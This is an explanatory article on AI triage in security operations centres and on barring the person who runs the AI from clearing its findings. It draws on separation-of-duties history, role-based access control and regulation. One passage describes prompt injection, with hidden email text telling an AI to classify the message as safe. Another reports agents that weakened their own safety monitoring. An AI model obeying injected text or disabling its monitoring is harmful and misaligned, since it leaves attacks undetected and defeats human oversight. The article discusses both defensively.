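# Separating AI recommendations from human decision authority in security operations centres

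## Security operations centres, AI recommendations and the authority to decide

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks. Detection tools alert it to activity that may be an attack, and its analysts work out which alerts need a response. Many SOCs now give part of that work to AI systems, often built on large language models, that search the logs and propose an answer. Some organisations keep the final decision with a person, and some of these also bar whoever ran the AI from signing off its findings.

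SOCs commonly divide their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which tier 1 does triage, the first investigation of each alert. Tier 2 investigates the incidents that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attackers. The central tool is the SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs and alerts from all the other tools.

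### One alert from detection to closure

Suppose an employee's account logs in from Leeds at 9:00 and from São Paulo at 9:40. Nobody travels that fast, so the login system raises an "impossible traveller" alert, and the SIEM places it in the analysts' queue.

A tier-1 analyst picks up the alert. Microsoft's *How To* guide for investigating risky logins recommends checking whether the company has registered the device, whether this person normally uses that application, browser and network address, and what else the account did around the same time. A large download of files from a new location would be a strong sign of compromise. An address belonging to the company's VPN, which routes staff traffic through a server elsewhere, would be a harmless explanation. The analyst can also ask the employee, preferably by phone, since an intruder with access to the account may be reading its email and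 chat.

If the employee was in Leeds all morning and the VPN doesn't explain the sign-in, somebody else probably has the password. An administrator shuts the intruder out by resetting the password, blocking the account or revoking its open sessions. Tier 2 then checks what the intruder reached and whether other accounts show the same pattern. The last step is to close the incident, which leaves a record. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, nobody can close an incident without choosing a classification.

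An AI system can take over most of the middle steps in this sequence. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of SOC practitioners, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees reported already using a language model to triage impossible-traveller alerts. Such a system returns a finding that consists of its evidence, a proposed verdict and a proposed action.

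### Verdicts and the two errors

A verdict is the recorded decision on an alert, and three are usually enough: malicious, benign or uncertain. Products divide them further. Sentinel has five categories: true attacks, suspicious but expected activity, false positives caused by a wrong rule, false positives caused by wrong data, and undetermined cases. Expel, which runs security monitoring for other companies, includes "inconclusive" in its list of closing reasons, *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections*, for cases where the analyst lacks the evidence for a strong call either way. Clearing an alert means recording that it needs no further action.

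Analysts are right to clear most alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC, at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, received between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% reflected failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. The exact shares will not carry over to a bank, because the data come from a single research network that is unusually open to outsiders and leave out alerts from individual computers. The general pattern has support in *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, where practitioners attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

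Better detection rules would not remove the problem of false alerts, because part of it comes from how rare attacks are. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) restates computer scientist Stefan Axelsson's argument that when attacks are very rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts. If 100 of a million logins are hostile, a detector that flags 99% of the hostile logins and 1% of the rest raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. An analyst who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right nearly every time, so overall accuracy is very weak evidence of whether anyone is checking.

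Triage can fail by closing an alert about a real attack as benign or by escalating a harmless one. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that these errors are unequal because a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack continues undetected, whereas a needless escalation only takes up an analyst's attention for a while.

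Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, put a number on the inequality. They work at Amazon Web Services and tested an investigation agent on 794 simulated cases. Their score combines *D*, the share of real attacks that the agent detects, with *R*, the share of benign alerts that it correctly dismisses. In the form that reproduces their result, it is

*F* = 10*DR* / (9*R* + *D*)

The 9 means that detection counts nine times as heavily as dismissal. The agent detected 97.1% of attacks and dismissed 73.4% of benign alerts, for a score of 0.94. If the two rates were swapped, so that the agent missed more than a quarter of attacks but raised hardly any false alarms, the score would fall to 0.75. The weight of nine is based on a judgement about relative harm, not on measured losses.

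False alarms also do more harm collectively than each one suggests, because investigating them takes time away from other alerts. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey by the AI vendor Prophet Security, reported an average investigation time of about 75 minutes. Sixty percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter.

How often an AI system makes the more harmful error of missing an attack depends a great deal on its design. The Amazon agent missed 14 of 475 attacks. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs on a replay of a recorded intrusion, and each dismissed at least 40% of the attack-related alerts. Their own design, in which one agent challenges another's proposed verdict before a third decides, missed 3.1%. That test was narrow, since 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning.

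### Recommending, recording and responding

People often say that AI "handles" an alert without distinguishing between three separate acts. Producing a recommendation changes only the finding itself. Recording a verdict changes the alert's official status and usually determines whether anyone looks at it again. Carrying out a response, such as blocking an account, changes what an attacker or an innocent employee can do.

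Containment can come before the verdict. Under Microsoft's guide, administrators contain a risky login first and investigate further afterwards if the verdict is still open. The recorded verdict can also affect how later logins are assessed. In Entra, Microsoft's login service, marking a login as safe indicates that similar logins should not count as risky in future, while dismissing the risk leaves similar logins under evaluation. Wrongly marking a login as safe can therefore weaken detection of the next attack as well as closing the case on this one.

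Organisations combine the three acts in different ways, and three arrangements cover most of the ground.

In the first, the AI gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, but a person makes the decision and must record it before anything closes.

In the second arrangement, the AI closes the alerts it judges benign and passes on the rest. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent works this way. It starts when a supported alert arrives, resolves the alert as a false positive if it judges it a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the threat real. It covers phishing reports and, in preview, other alerts including those about password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. Analysts routinely see the harmless alerts the AI passes on, but they see the real threats it wrongly closes only if someone reviews the closed alerts.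 This is the main issue in [the arguments over automatic closure](#).

In the third, the AI both decides and acts. The security company Sophos comes close to this. According to an interview with one of its security chiefs in PCQuest, its managed service closes more than half of its cases through autonomous functions and may restrict a suspicious process or stop a user from opening new sessions before the investigation ends. Cases that stay uncertain can go to a senior analyst.

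*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) draws finer distinctions, with five levels from fully manual work to minimal human oversight. The first arrangement roughly matches its levels 1 and 2, where analysts keep control or approve critical actions. The other two fall at level 3 or above, where analysts step in only for exceptional cases.

### Who runs the AI and who decides

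The operator is the person who configures, instructs or runs the AI system. That may be an analyst who asks it to investigate one alert, or an engineer who wrote its standing instructions months ago. The reviewer is a person with authority to record the verdict after considering the AI's finding.

An agent identity is the account under which the AI itself acts, with its own permissions and log entries. It lets an auditor tell the AI's actions from a person's, and it limits what the AI can do. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* recommends one so that the agent holds only the permissions triage requires, rather than an administrator's full set. However, Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes agents that run in the security context of whichever user last saved the configuration, so their access is tied to that user's.

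Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve its payment. Role-based access control (RBAC) is the usual way to enforce such rules. An administrator grants permissions to roles, such as "analyst" or "auditor", and then assigns people to the roles. Microsoft notes that Entra greys out the buttons for confirming or dismissing a risky login for anyone whose role lacks the privilege. Formal separation rules can also depend on who did what on a particular case.

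Requiring "a human in the loop" means only that a person must decide before the verdict takes effect, and that person can be the operator. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied a university SOC where analysts could choose to run an AI companion on live alerts from their own work, and examined whether they would use its recommendation to close their tickets. An analyst who does so is both the human in the loop and the operator.

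Independent review also happens without a person in the loop. For example, an engineer sets up an agent that closes benign alerts overnight, and a colleague reviews a sample of the closures a week later. The colleague is independent of the engineer, but nobody was in the loop when the agent closed the alerts. An organisation that wants both protections must require that a person decides before an alert is closed and that this person did not run the AI on that alert.

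Sources use "human-in-the-loop" to mean different things. The 2025 framework applies it to level 3, where the AI carries out defined tasks by itself and calls on analysts only in exceptional cases. The Sophos interview uses it for direct human approval and uses "on the loop" for supervision of automated decisions. A policy that uses "human-in-the-loop" without specifying who must approve what, and when, could describe either arrangement.

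Having a second person does not guarantee a careful check, because people tend to follow automated advice without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. A second person may also not always be available. In Kohgadai's survey, 18% of SOCs had fewer than five full-time analysts, which makes it hard to keep two on duty through the night.

### How widely SOCs use AI

Surveys from 2026 put the share of SOCs using AI at between about 40% and nearly 80%, partly because they count different things. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives the fullest account of working practice. Companies that sell AI for security work paid for most of the other surveys, including Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) and Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity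 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 444 SOC analysts, administrators and managers | Several, including Dataminr | 79% use AI or machine-learning tools |
| Crogl | 649 IT and security practitioners in North America | Crogl; Ponemon Institute ran the survey | 57% of organisations with a SOC use AI in it |
| Kohgadai | 250 security leaders and practitioners | Prophet Security; ViB ran the survey | 40% run AI in the SOC; 56% are evaluating or piloting it |
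| Darktrace | More than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries | Darktrace | Generative AI is in 77% of security stacks |

*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November that another vendor, Dropzone AI, had found 39% using AI in full production. The lower figures cover AI that a SOC runs as part of its operations, while the higher ones include any tool that contains AI.

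SOCs have adopted AI faster than it has produced results. In the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, a survey of roughly 200 SOCs, about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the remaining 71% reported some value or none (reported in The Hacker News, 2026).

Most SOCs that use AI keep some decision authority with people. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% required a person to review every verdict before closure. For response actions, 44% let the AI recommend actions for a person to execute, 13% limited it to read-only triage, and the other 43% let it carry out low-risk or medium-risk actions on its own. No respondent gave it full autonomy. Only about 100 of the 250 respondents were using AI, so these percentages probably come from a small sample.

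Crowley's 79% is made up of 36% of respondents who had made AI a defined part of SOC operations and 43% who were using it outside any defined workflow. An analyst in the larger group may paste an alert into a chatbot, read the answer and close the ticket under their own name. The SOC then has no agent identity in its logs and no separate finding to review, so it cannot apply a rule about who may clear the AI's findings.

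## Why the person who runs the AI may be barred from clearing its findings

An analyst who closes a ticket based on a chatbot's answer is both operator and reviewer. Some organisations forbid this even when the AI is an official part of the SOC. In these organisations, whoever ran the AI on an alert can comment on the finding, but someone else must record the verdict. This is a form of per-finding separation, which bars people from recording the verdict on any finding they helped to produce, whatever their roles.

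Supporters of the rule can point to dishonest insiders, the biases and workload of honest analysts, the operator's control over the AI, manipulation by attackers, and the need for clear records. Several of these arguments support a careful check by anyone, or a better log, but not the need for a second person.

The rule also has to address two mistakes that produce a false closure, meaning a real attack recorded as benign. The AI may report a real attack and the person clearing the finding may dismiss the warning, or the AI may report that a real attack is harmless and the person may accept that. If a SOC requires a second opinion only when an analyst overrules the AI, it guards against the first mistake but not the second.

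### Origins in accounting and computer security

Businesses divided sensitive tasks between people long before they had computers. The computer scientist Roger Needham applied the idea to computer systems in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key because different people or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use two keys for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces require two people to give the command to fire a nuclear weapon.

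Requiring two keys protects a single act, but fraud in a business usually takes several. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney built on this in their 1987 paper "A Comparison of Military and Commercial Data Security Policy". They argued that military systems mainly protected secrets, while companies mainly needed to protect their records from fraud and error. If one employee authorises a purchase, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment, no one employee can invent a supplier and collect the money. Clark and Wilson also held that a person who can create or certify a procedure for changing the records should not be able to run it on live data. An engineer who writes a triage agent's instructions and then clears its findings is in much the same position as a person who does both.

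That October, the US National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* credits the meeting with laying a foundation for a model of information integrity.

Staff need not be assigned permanently to one duty. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques against others, provided she never issues a cheque against a voucher she prepared. Similarly, an analyst under the operator rule can run the AI on one alert and review a colleague's finding on the next.

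Separation of duties now appears as control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies select their safeguards. The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access permissions that support the separation. NIST says the aim is to limit the abuse of authorised privileges and reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", acknowledging that two people who agree to cheat can still do so.

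NIST also advises organisations to consider all their systems when they write the policy, because a violation can span several of them. In a SOC, the AI platform and the ticketing system are often separate products. Each may have sensible permissions on its own, while the same analyst runs the AI in one and clears its finding in the other.

### An insider on the response team

The person investigating an intrusion may be the person who committed it. Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer with access to his employer's cloud credentials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he used that access in December 2020 to download gigabytes of confidential data while interviewing for a job elsewhere. He altered the company's log retention policies, and he renamed session files to make his coworkers look responsible.

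In January 2021, while working on the team repairing the damage, Sharp sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. When the company refused to pay, he published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower and fed journalists false stories about the breach. The company's share price fell by about 20%. The department calls the employer "Company-1", but Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) identified it as the network equipment maker Ubiquiti. The judge rejected Sharp's claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill".

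The case supports only the premise that an insider can work on the response to his own intrusion. The department's account does not mention AI or describe Sharp clearing any alerts.

Suppose someone in Sharp's position runs a triage AI on the alert that his own download set off. If the AI reports a theft, the operator rule stops him from dismissing the warning. If he has misled the AI into reporting the download as a scheduled backup, the rule sends this false all-clear to a colleague, who will catch it only by checking something other than the AI's summary, such as whether a backup was due that night.

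The rule does not stop the insider from altering logs before anyone reads them. A different part of AC-5 is more useful here, because NIST recommends that staff who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit system. An insider who cannot change log settings has a harder time misleading both the AI and the reviewer.

The operator rule also doesn't stop an insider who is the reviewer. If a colleague runs the AI and it correctly flags the insider's activity, the insider can clear the finding because they had no part in producing it. Preventing this requires a conflict-of-interest rule that bars people from handling any alert involving their own accounts or activity. NIST suggests rotating the people who share a two-person task to make collusion harder.

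### Attachment to a theory and pressure to finish

Most analysts are honest, so in daily work the rule has to justify itself mainly by preventing mistakes. One source of mistakes is attachment to one's own theory, which can lead an analyst to accept a wrong all-clear or reject a correct warning. For example, an analyst who suspects that the São Paulo login came through the company VPN may ask the AI to check and treat a vague answer as confirmation. If the AI replies that the address does not belong to the VPN, the same analyst may decide that the AI's list of addresses is out of date. An engineer who spent months building the triage agent may be attached to the tool itself, and so be more tempted to agree with whatever it proposes.

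A separate reviewer has the advantage of not having chosen the theory or built the tool. This advantage shrinks if the finding arrives with a note reading "VPN, safe to close", because the reviewer then starts from the operator's theory. It also shrinks if the reviewer is on the engineer's project team and wants the tool to succeed.

Incentives create pressure to close tickets. Clearing an alert takes seconds, while investigating it properly can take more than an hour. If managers count closed tickets, an analyst near the end of a shift benefits from any verdict that closes one. Accepting the AI's all-clear is the quickest option. When the AI reports an attack, calling it a false alarm is still quicker than phoning the employee and tracing the downloads.

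Under the operator rule, the analyst can no longer gain this time by clearing the finding, but the reviewer still can, because she has her own queue and probably the same targets. Two busy colleagues may start approving each other's findings as a courtesy, without meaning to be dishonest. Permission settings cannot change how reviewers are judged, so separation counters this pressure only if managers judge them on something other than speed.

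### What the operator can do to a finding

Attachment and haste affect how a person reads a finding. The operator can also affect what the finding contains by choosing the instructions, the model, the data the AI may search and the number of times it runs.

A standing instruction to treat logins from a partner company's network as expected may be sensible when an engineer writes it. If an attacker later breaks into the partner, the same instruction causes the AI to clear a series of true warnings. Wording can also change what the AI looks for in a single alert, as when an operator asks "Is there any reason to keep this open?" instead of "What would show that someone has stolen this account?" An operator can also switch to a cheaper model that overlooks more.

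Reruns are a problem because language models can give different answers to the same question. Let *m* be the probability that one run wrongly reports a given attack as benign. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* runs does so is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If *m* is 3%, close to the miss rate of the Amazon agent in SIR-Bench, the chance of at least one all-clear is 14% in five runs and 26% in ten. Real runs are not fully independent, because they use the same evidence and share the model's weaknesses, so the figure for ten runs is probably between 3% and 26%. Operators often have good reasons to run the AI again, such as a log search that timed out. A reviewer who receives only the last run cannot tell whether the operator was fixing a problem like this or trying to get a convenient answer.

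Separation leaves this power in place, but the person who used it cannot also approve the result, and a reviewer with no stake in it can ask why there were four runs. To do that, the reviewer needs a record of the instructions, the model and every attempt. NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) recommends that organisations version and track the prompts, thresholds, model configurations and guardrail rules of AI used for defence. It warns that even a small change to an AI system can have effects that nobody can predict without testing.

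This argument for the rule depends more than any other on how current AI works. A conventional detection rule gives the same answer every time an analyst runs it. To get a different answer, the analyst has to change the detection rule, which leaves a trace.

It is also hard to decide whether the engineer who wrote the agent's standing instructions should count as an operator, because she influenced every finding made under them. Counting her would bar her from reviewing any alert the agent handles, but leaving her out would exempt the person with the most influence from that restriction. An organisation can reduce the problem by having a second person approve each change to the instructions, as software teams do with changes to code.

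### Text written by the attacker

Attackers can shape findings too, because the AI reads text that they wrote. They choose the wording of phishing emails, the names of malicious files and some of the commands that end up in the logs. An email might include white text on a white background saying that the security team has approved the message and that any automated reader should classify it as safe. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so it may follow an instruction that it finds in the evidence, which security researchers call prompt injection. In a SOC, attackers would most likely use it to get a false all-clear, although they could also trigger false warnings to keep the analysts busy.

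Barring the operator from clearing findings does little to stop an attacker who hides a sentence in an email to mislead the AI. An operator who opens the original email can spot the sentence as easily as anyone else, and she may be better placed to do so than a colleague if she watched the AI abandon a search halfway through. A second person who reads only the AI's summary will pass along the answer the attacker wanted.

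The useful protection against prompt injection is a reviewer who examines the original evidence and knows what manipulation looks like. Megas and colleagues recommend training analysts to recognise hallucinations, bias and manipulated responses before they act on an AI's output. Prompt injection is therefore a strong reason to require human review, but a weak reason to bar the AI's operator from doing it.

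### Names in the log

When one person runs the AI and clears its finding under the same account, an auditor may be unable to tell whether that person judged the evidence or accepted the finding without doing so. Recording different names for the two steps shows who produced the finding and who accepted it. NIST lists separate controls for linking information to the identities of its producer and its reviewer. It also warns that shared accounts weaken accountability.

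Good records do not strictly require two people. If the AI acts under its own agent identity and the ticketing system logs the analyst's verdict separately, an auditor can compare that verdict with what the AI proposed, even when the same analyst started the run. Megas and colleagues recommend giving AI systems unique and traceable identities for this purpose.

Two names also do not prove that two people took part. Maxwell Schultz, a contractor in Ohio, broke into his former employer's network after losing his job in 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that he used another employee's account to mask the intrusion, and that the investigation initially focused on that account. An operator who can use a colleague's account can appear to satisfy a separation rule while doing both jobs.

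Adding a second person can also blur responsibility, because the operator may assume that the reviewer will check the evidence while the reviewer assumes that the operator already has, leaving it unchecked. The policy needs to state which of them is responsible for the verdict.

### When an agent runs the investigation

AI agents can start investigations, call other agents and change the systems they work on, so the case for dividing authority applies to them too. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A SOC can separate authority by permitting a triage agent to read evidence and write findings, but not to clear them or change the logs that people use to check its work. This precaution makes sense whether the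 danger comes from a misunderstood instruction, a manipulated model or something harder to explain.

Megas and colleagues advise organisations to take the same precautions with defensive AI agents as with privileged users, and to review their permissions periodically.

The agent's permissions also affect whether the rule works on people. NIST cautions that software running with higher privileges than the person who starts it can indirectly give that person powers nobody assigned to them. An operator without permission to clear alerts could instruct an agent that has it to close one, and a rule that restricts only human accounts would not prevent this.

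A second agent does not solve the problem either if one operator controls both. In a design like that of Tsegai and colleagues, an operator who writes the instructions for the investigator, the challenger and the judge can influence all three. Extra agents may catch more of the model's mistakes without limiting the operator's power.

### Laws, standards and official guidance

None of the provisions below explicitly bars the person who runs the AI from clearing its findings. Some require different people to perform conflicting duties, some require only human oversight, and others require neither.

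AC-5 is one of the rules that require different people, but each organisation chooses which duties to separate. If a SOC documents running the AI on an alert and recording the verdict on its finding as conflicting duties, AC-5 requires it to set permissions that keep them separate. A SOC that doesn't list them can comply with AC-5 while its operators clear findings from their own AI runs. NIST's stricter dual-authorisation control requires two authorised people to approve an action before the system carries it out, but the organisation again decides which actions it covers.

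Control 5.3 of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, similarly requires organisations to segregate conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility, but does not specify which duties conflict. EU Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 applies almost the same wording, with the added words "where applicable", to managed security providers (companies that run SOCs for others), cloud services and several other kinds of digital business. A provider could reasonably conclude that operating the AI and clearing its findings are conflicting duties, but the regulation does not specify this.

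Bank regulators have come closest to the reasoning behind the operator rule. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models that banks use to make decisions. It advised that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. But validation tests whether a model works in general, so a loan officer could still use a validated model's score to decide a single application. Applied to a SOC, the guidance would stop operators from certifying the AI's accuracy but would let them clear individual alerts.

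Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires a two-person check for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's recitals allow the person operating the system to be one of the two, so this check, unlike the operator rule, does not bar the operator from verifying a match.

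For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires only human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. The overseer and the operator can be the same person. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

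Most SOC tools will probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that detects insider threats could be an exception if it monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, since the list covers some AI used to manage workers. Article 14 requires neither a separate reviewer nor human oversight for an ordinary tool that triages network alerts.

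Megas and colleagues' draft applies more directly to SOCs, but it is voluntary. It recommends that policies for AI-enabled defence include human review to catch false positives and false negatives before anyone makes a risk decision. It also recommends making a human responsible for an AI system's actions. Its provisions on access repeat the general principle of separation of duties and cite AC-5, but their specific advice is about the agents' own permissions. None of these provisions requires the operator and the reviewer to be different people. Comments on the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST planned to publish an initial public draft later that year.

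Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI takes a similar approach to oversight, asking organisations to define when a person must approve an agent's action. Other recommendations in the NIST draft, such as tracking prompts, do not call for oversight or for duties to be split between people, though a reviewer would depend on the records they produce.

An auditor working from these texts could therefore fault a SOC for ignoring conflicts of duty in general, but would have much less ground to fault an operator for clearing one AI finding unless the organisation's own policy prohibited it.

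### The operator's knowledge of the case

One objection is that the rule takes the decision away from the person who understands the alert best. An analyst who has spent half an hour questioning the AI knows which searches failed, which explanations she has ruled out and how the employee sounded on the phone. A reviewer has to reconstruct this from notes, will miss some of it, and may overturn a correct judgement as a result.

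The rule stops the operator from recording the verdict, but it can still let her recommend one, explain her reasons and answer the reviewer's questions. If she writes her reasons down, the reviewer can check them. For example, if she ruled out the VPN because a colleague told her it was offline, the reviewer can find out whether it was. The 2011 bank guidance handled a similar problem by letting developers and users do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically.

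The more persuasive the operator's explanation, the less independent the review becomes. A SOC can ask the reviewer to look at the evidence before reading the recommendation, but this takes longer and makes less use of the operator's knowledge.

The strength of the objection depends on what the operator did. It is strongest when a skilled analyst guided the AI through every step of a long investigation. It is weak when the operator is an engineer who wrote the agent's instructions months earlier and never saw the alert, or an analyst who pressed a button and waited for an answer, because neither knows much more than the reviewer.

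### Small teams

The harder objection is that many SOCs cannot spare a second person. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Keeping two on duty takes 8.4 people, so a SOC with fewer than five full-time analysts cannot do it.

The rule restricts only clearing, so an operator alone at 3 a.m. can still block the account or isolate the computer, record why, and leave the verdict open until a colleague arrives. If the alert proves harmless, an employee has lost access for a few hours. The rule offers less protection when the AI reports that nothing is wrong, because the operator has no reason to contain anything and an attack that the AI has missed can continue until the morning review. If the operator had been allowed to accept the all-clear, the attack would still have continued,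 and no further review would have been scheduled.

Urgent cases may need an exception. NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. It also provides for audited overrides, which let specified people bypass an access control under conditions the organisation has set in advance. An override suits a hospital that has to restore a blocked system at once. It is less suited to clearing a long queue, because queues are common and staff would soon use the override routinely. Small teams can also use substitute controls, such as later review by someone outside the SOC.

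Even when a second person is available to check the AI's findings, they might catch more attacks by doing other work. Suppose that one alert in 100 is a real attack, that the AI clears nearly all the harmless ones, and that checking one of its all-clears takes five minutes. In 1,000 hours, an analyst could fully investigate 800 new alerts at 75 minutes each, the average in Kohgadai's survey, and would come across about 8 attacks. In the same time, the analyst could instead check 12,000 of the AI's all-clears. These would include about 4 missed attacks if the AI misses 3% of attacks, and about 48 if it misses 40%, as the weaker designs tested by Tsegai and colleagues did.

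On these assumptions, the two uses of the analyst's time break even when the AI misses about 7% of attacks. The calculation favours the second check, because it assumes a reviewer can recognise every mistake in five minutes. If reviewers caught only half, the break-even point would rise to about 13%, and it would be higher still if the operator would have caught some of the same mistakes by reviewing her own finding. A small team with an accurate AI and a backlog of uninvestigated alerts therefore has a reasonable case against sending every all-clear to a second person, but only if it has measured how often the AI is wrong.

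## Designing permissions for recording verdicts

An organisation that adopts the operator rule needs software to apply it whenever someone tries to record a verdict. Role-based access control can check whether that person may record verdicts at all, but not whether they ran the AI on this particular alert, because the standard model keeps no history of what people have done to each object. Most of the design work goes into adding that history and preventing people from bypassing the rule.

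### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

The American national standard for RBAC, adopted in 2004, developed from the model in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu et al., 2001). In this model, a user is a person, and a role is a job function such as operator or reviewer. A permission is approval to perform an operation on an object, such as recording a verdict on a finding. A session is a period in which one user has activated some of their roles.

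Within a session, users have only the permissions of the roles they have activated. For example, if an analyst holds both the operator and reviewer roles but activates only the operator role, she can run the AI but cannot record a verdict.

Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user as a person for simplicity, and noted that the definition could extend to autonomous agents. A SOC extends it in this way when it gives an AI system its own account. The access system then treats the AI system like any other user, and an administrator could assign it the reviewer role by mistake. A rule that reserves verdicts for people therefore has to check whether the user is a person.

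### Static, dynamic and per-finding separation

Static separation bars anyone from holding both the operator and reviewer roles. If *roles*(*u*) is the set of roles that user *u* holds, then for every user

|*roles*(*u*) ∩ {operator, reviewer}| < 2

The expression counts how many of the two roles the user has, and the count must be less than two. The general form in the 2001 model takes any set of roles and any limit, so a company could bar anyone from holding three of its four purchasing roles. The system checks the rule when an administrator assigns a role and does not need to check it again.

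Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, considered static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reason to act in both roles. In a SOC with six analysts, static separation might leave three who can only run the AI and three who can only review, and every shift would need someone from each group.

Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not use them in the same session. If *active*(*s*) is the set of roles active in session *s*, then for every session

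|*active*(*s*) ∩ {operator, reviewer}| < 2

Ferraiolo and colleagues illustrate this with a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor. Before she can approve corrections to a cash drawer as supervisor, she has to drop the cashier role, which forces her to close her own drawer. The rule works for the cashier because leaving the role ends the work that created the conflict, but an AI finding stays open after its operator logs out.

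Per-finding separation looks at the person's connection to one finding. Let *C*(*f*) be the people who configured the AI for finding *f*, and *R*(*f*) the people who ran it. User *u* may record a verdict on *f* only if

*person*(*u*) ∧ *canRecord*(*u*) ∧ *u* ∉ *C*(*f*) ∪ *R*(*f*)

The system accepts a verdict only if the user is a person, has permission to record verdicts, and did not help configure or run the AI for that finding.

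### Running the AI on Monday and clearing its finding on Tuesday

On Monday Ana activates the operator role and runs the AI on the São Paulo login alert. The AI proposes a benign verdict, and she logs out. On Tuesday she logs in again, activates the reviewer role and tries to clear the finding.

Dynamic separation allows this because neither session contains both roles. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe the same sequence in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, and argue that a limit on sessions restricts how much power a person has at any one time but does not enforce separation of duties. The limit still has some value in a SOC, since an intruder who hijacks Ana's Monday session cannot use it to record verdicts.

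The per-finding rule blocks Ana on Tuesday and every later day, because her name is in *R*(*f*). She can still clear a finding from an AI run that her colleague Ben started.

Static separation would also have stopped Ana, since she could not have held both roles. But it fails if she transfers from the operators to the reviewers on Monday night. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who orders goods, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to authorise payments. He then authorises payment for his own order, without ever having held both permissions at once. They suggest either clearing all of a person's open tasks from the system before changing their permissions, or keeping a history of who performed each step.

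| Attempt | Static | Dynamic | Per-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana holds both roles and clears her own finding the next day | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ana changes from operator to reviewer overnight and clears her own finding | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ana runs the AI on one alert and clears Ben's finding on another the next day | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The per-finding rule has a close formal ancestor in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, by Chadwick, Xu and colleagues. One of their examples is a tax refund in which one clerk prepares a cheque, managers approve it, and a different clerk issues it. The same clerk may prepare one refund and issue another. Their notation lists the conflicting permissions, the number at which a conflict arises, and the context in which the rule applies. Adapted to a SOC, it would read

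MMEP({run AI, record verdict}, 2, "Finding=!")

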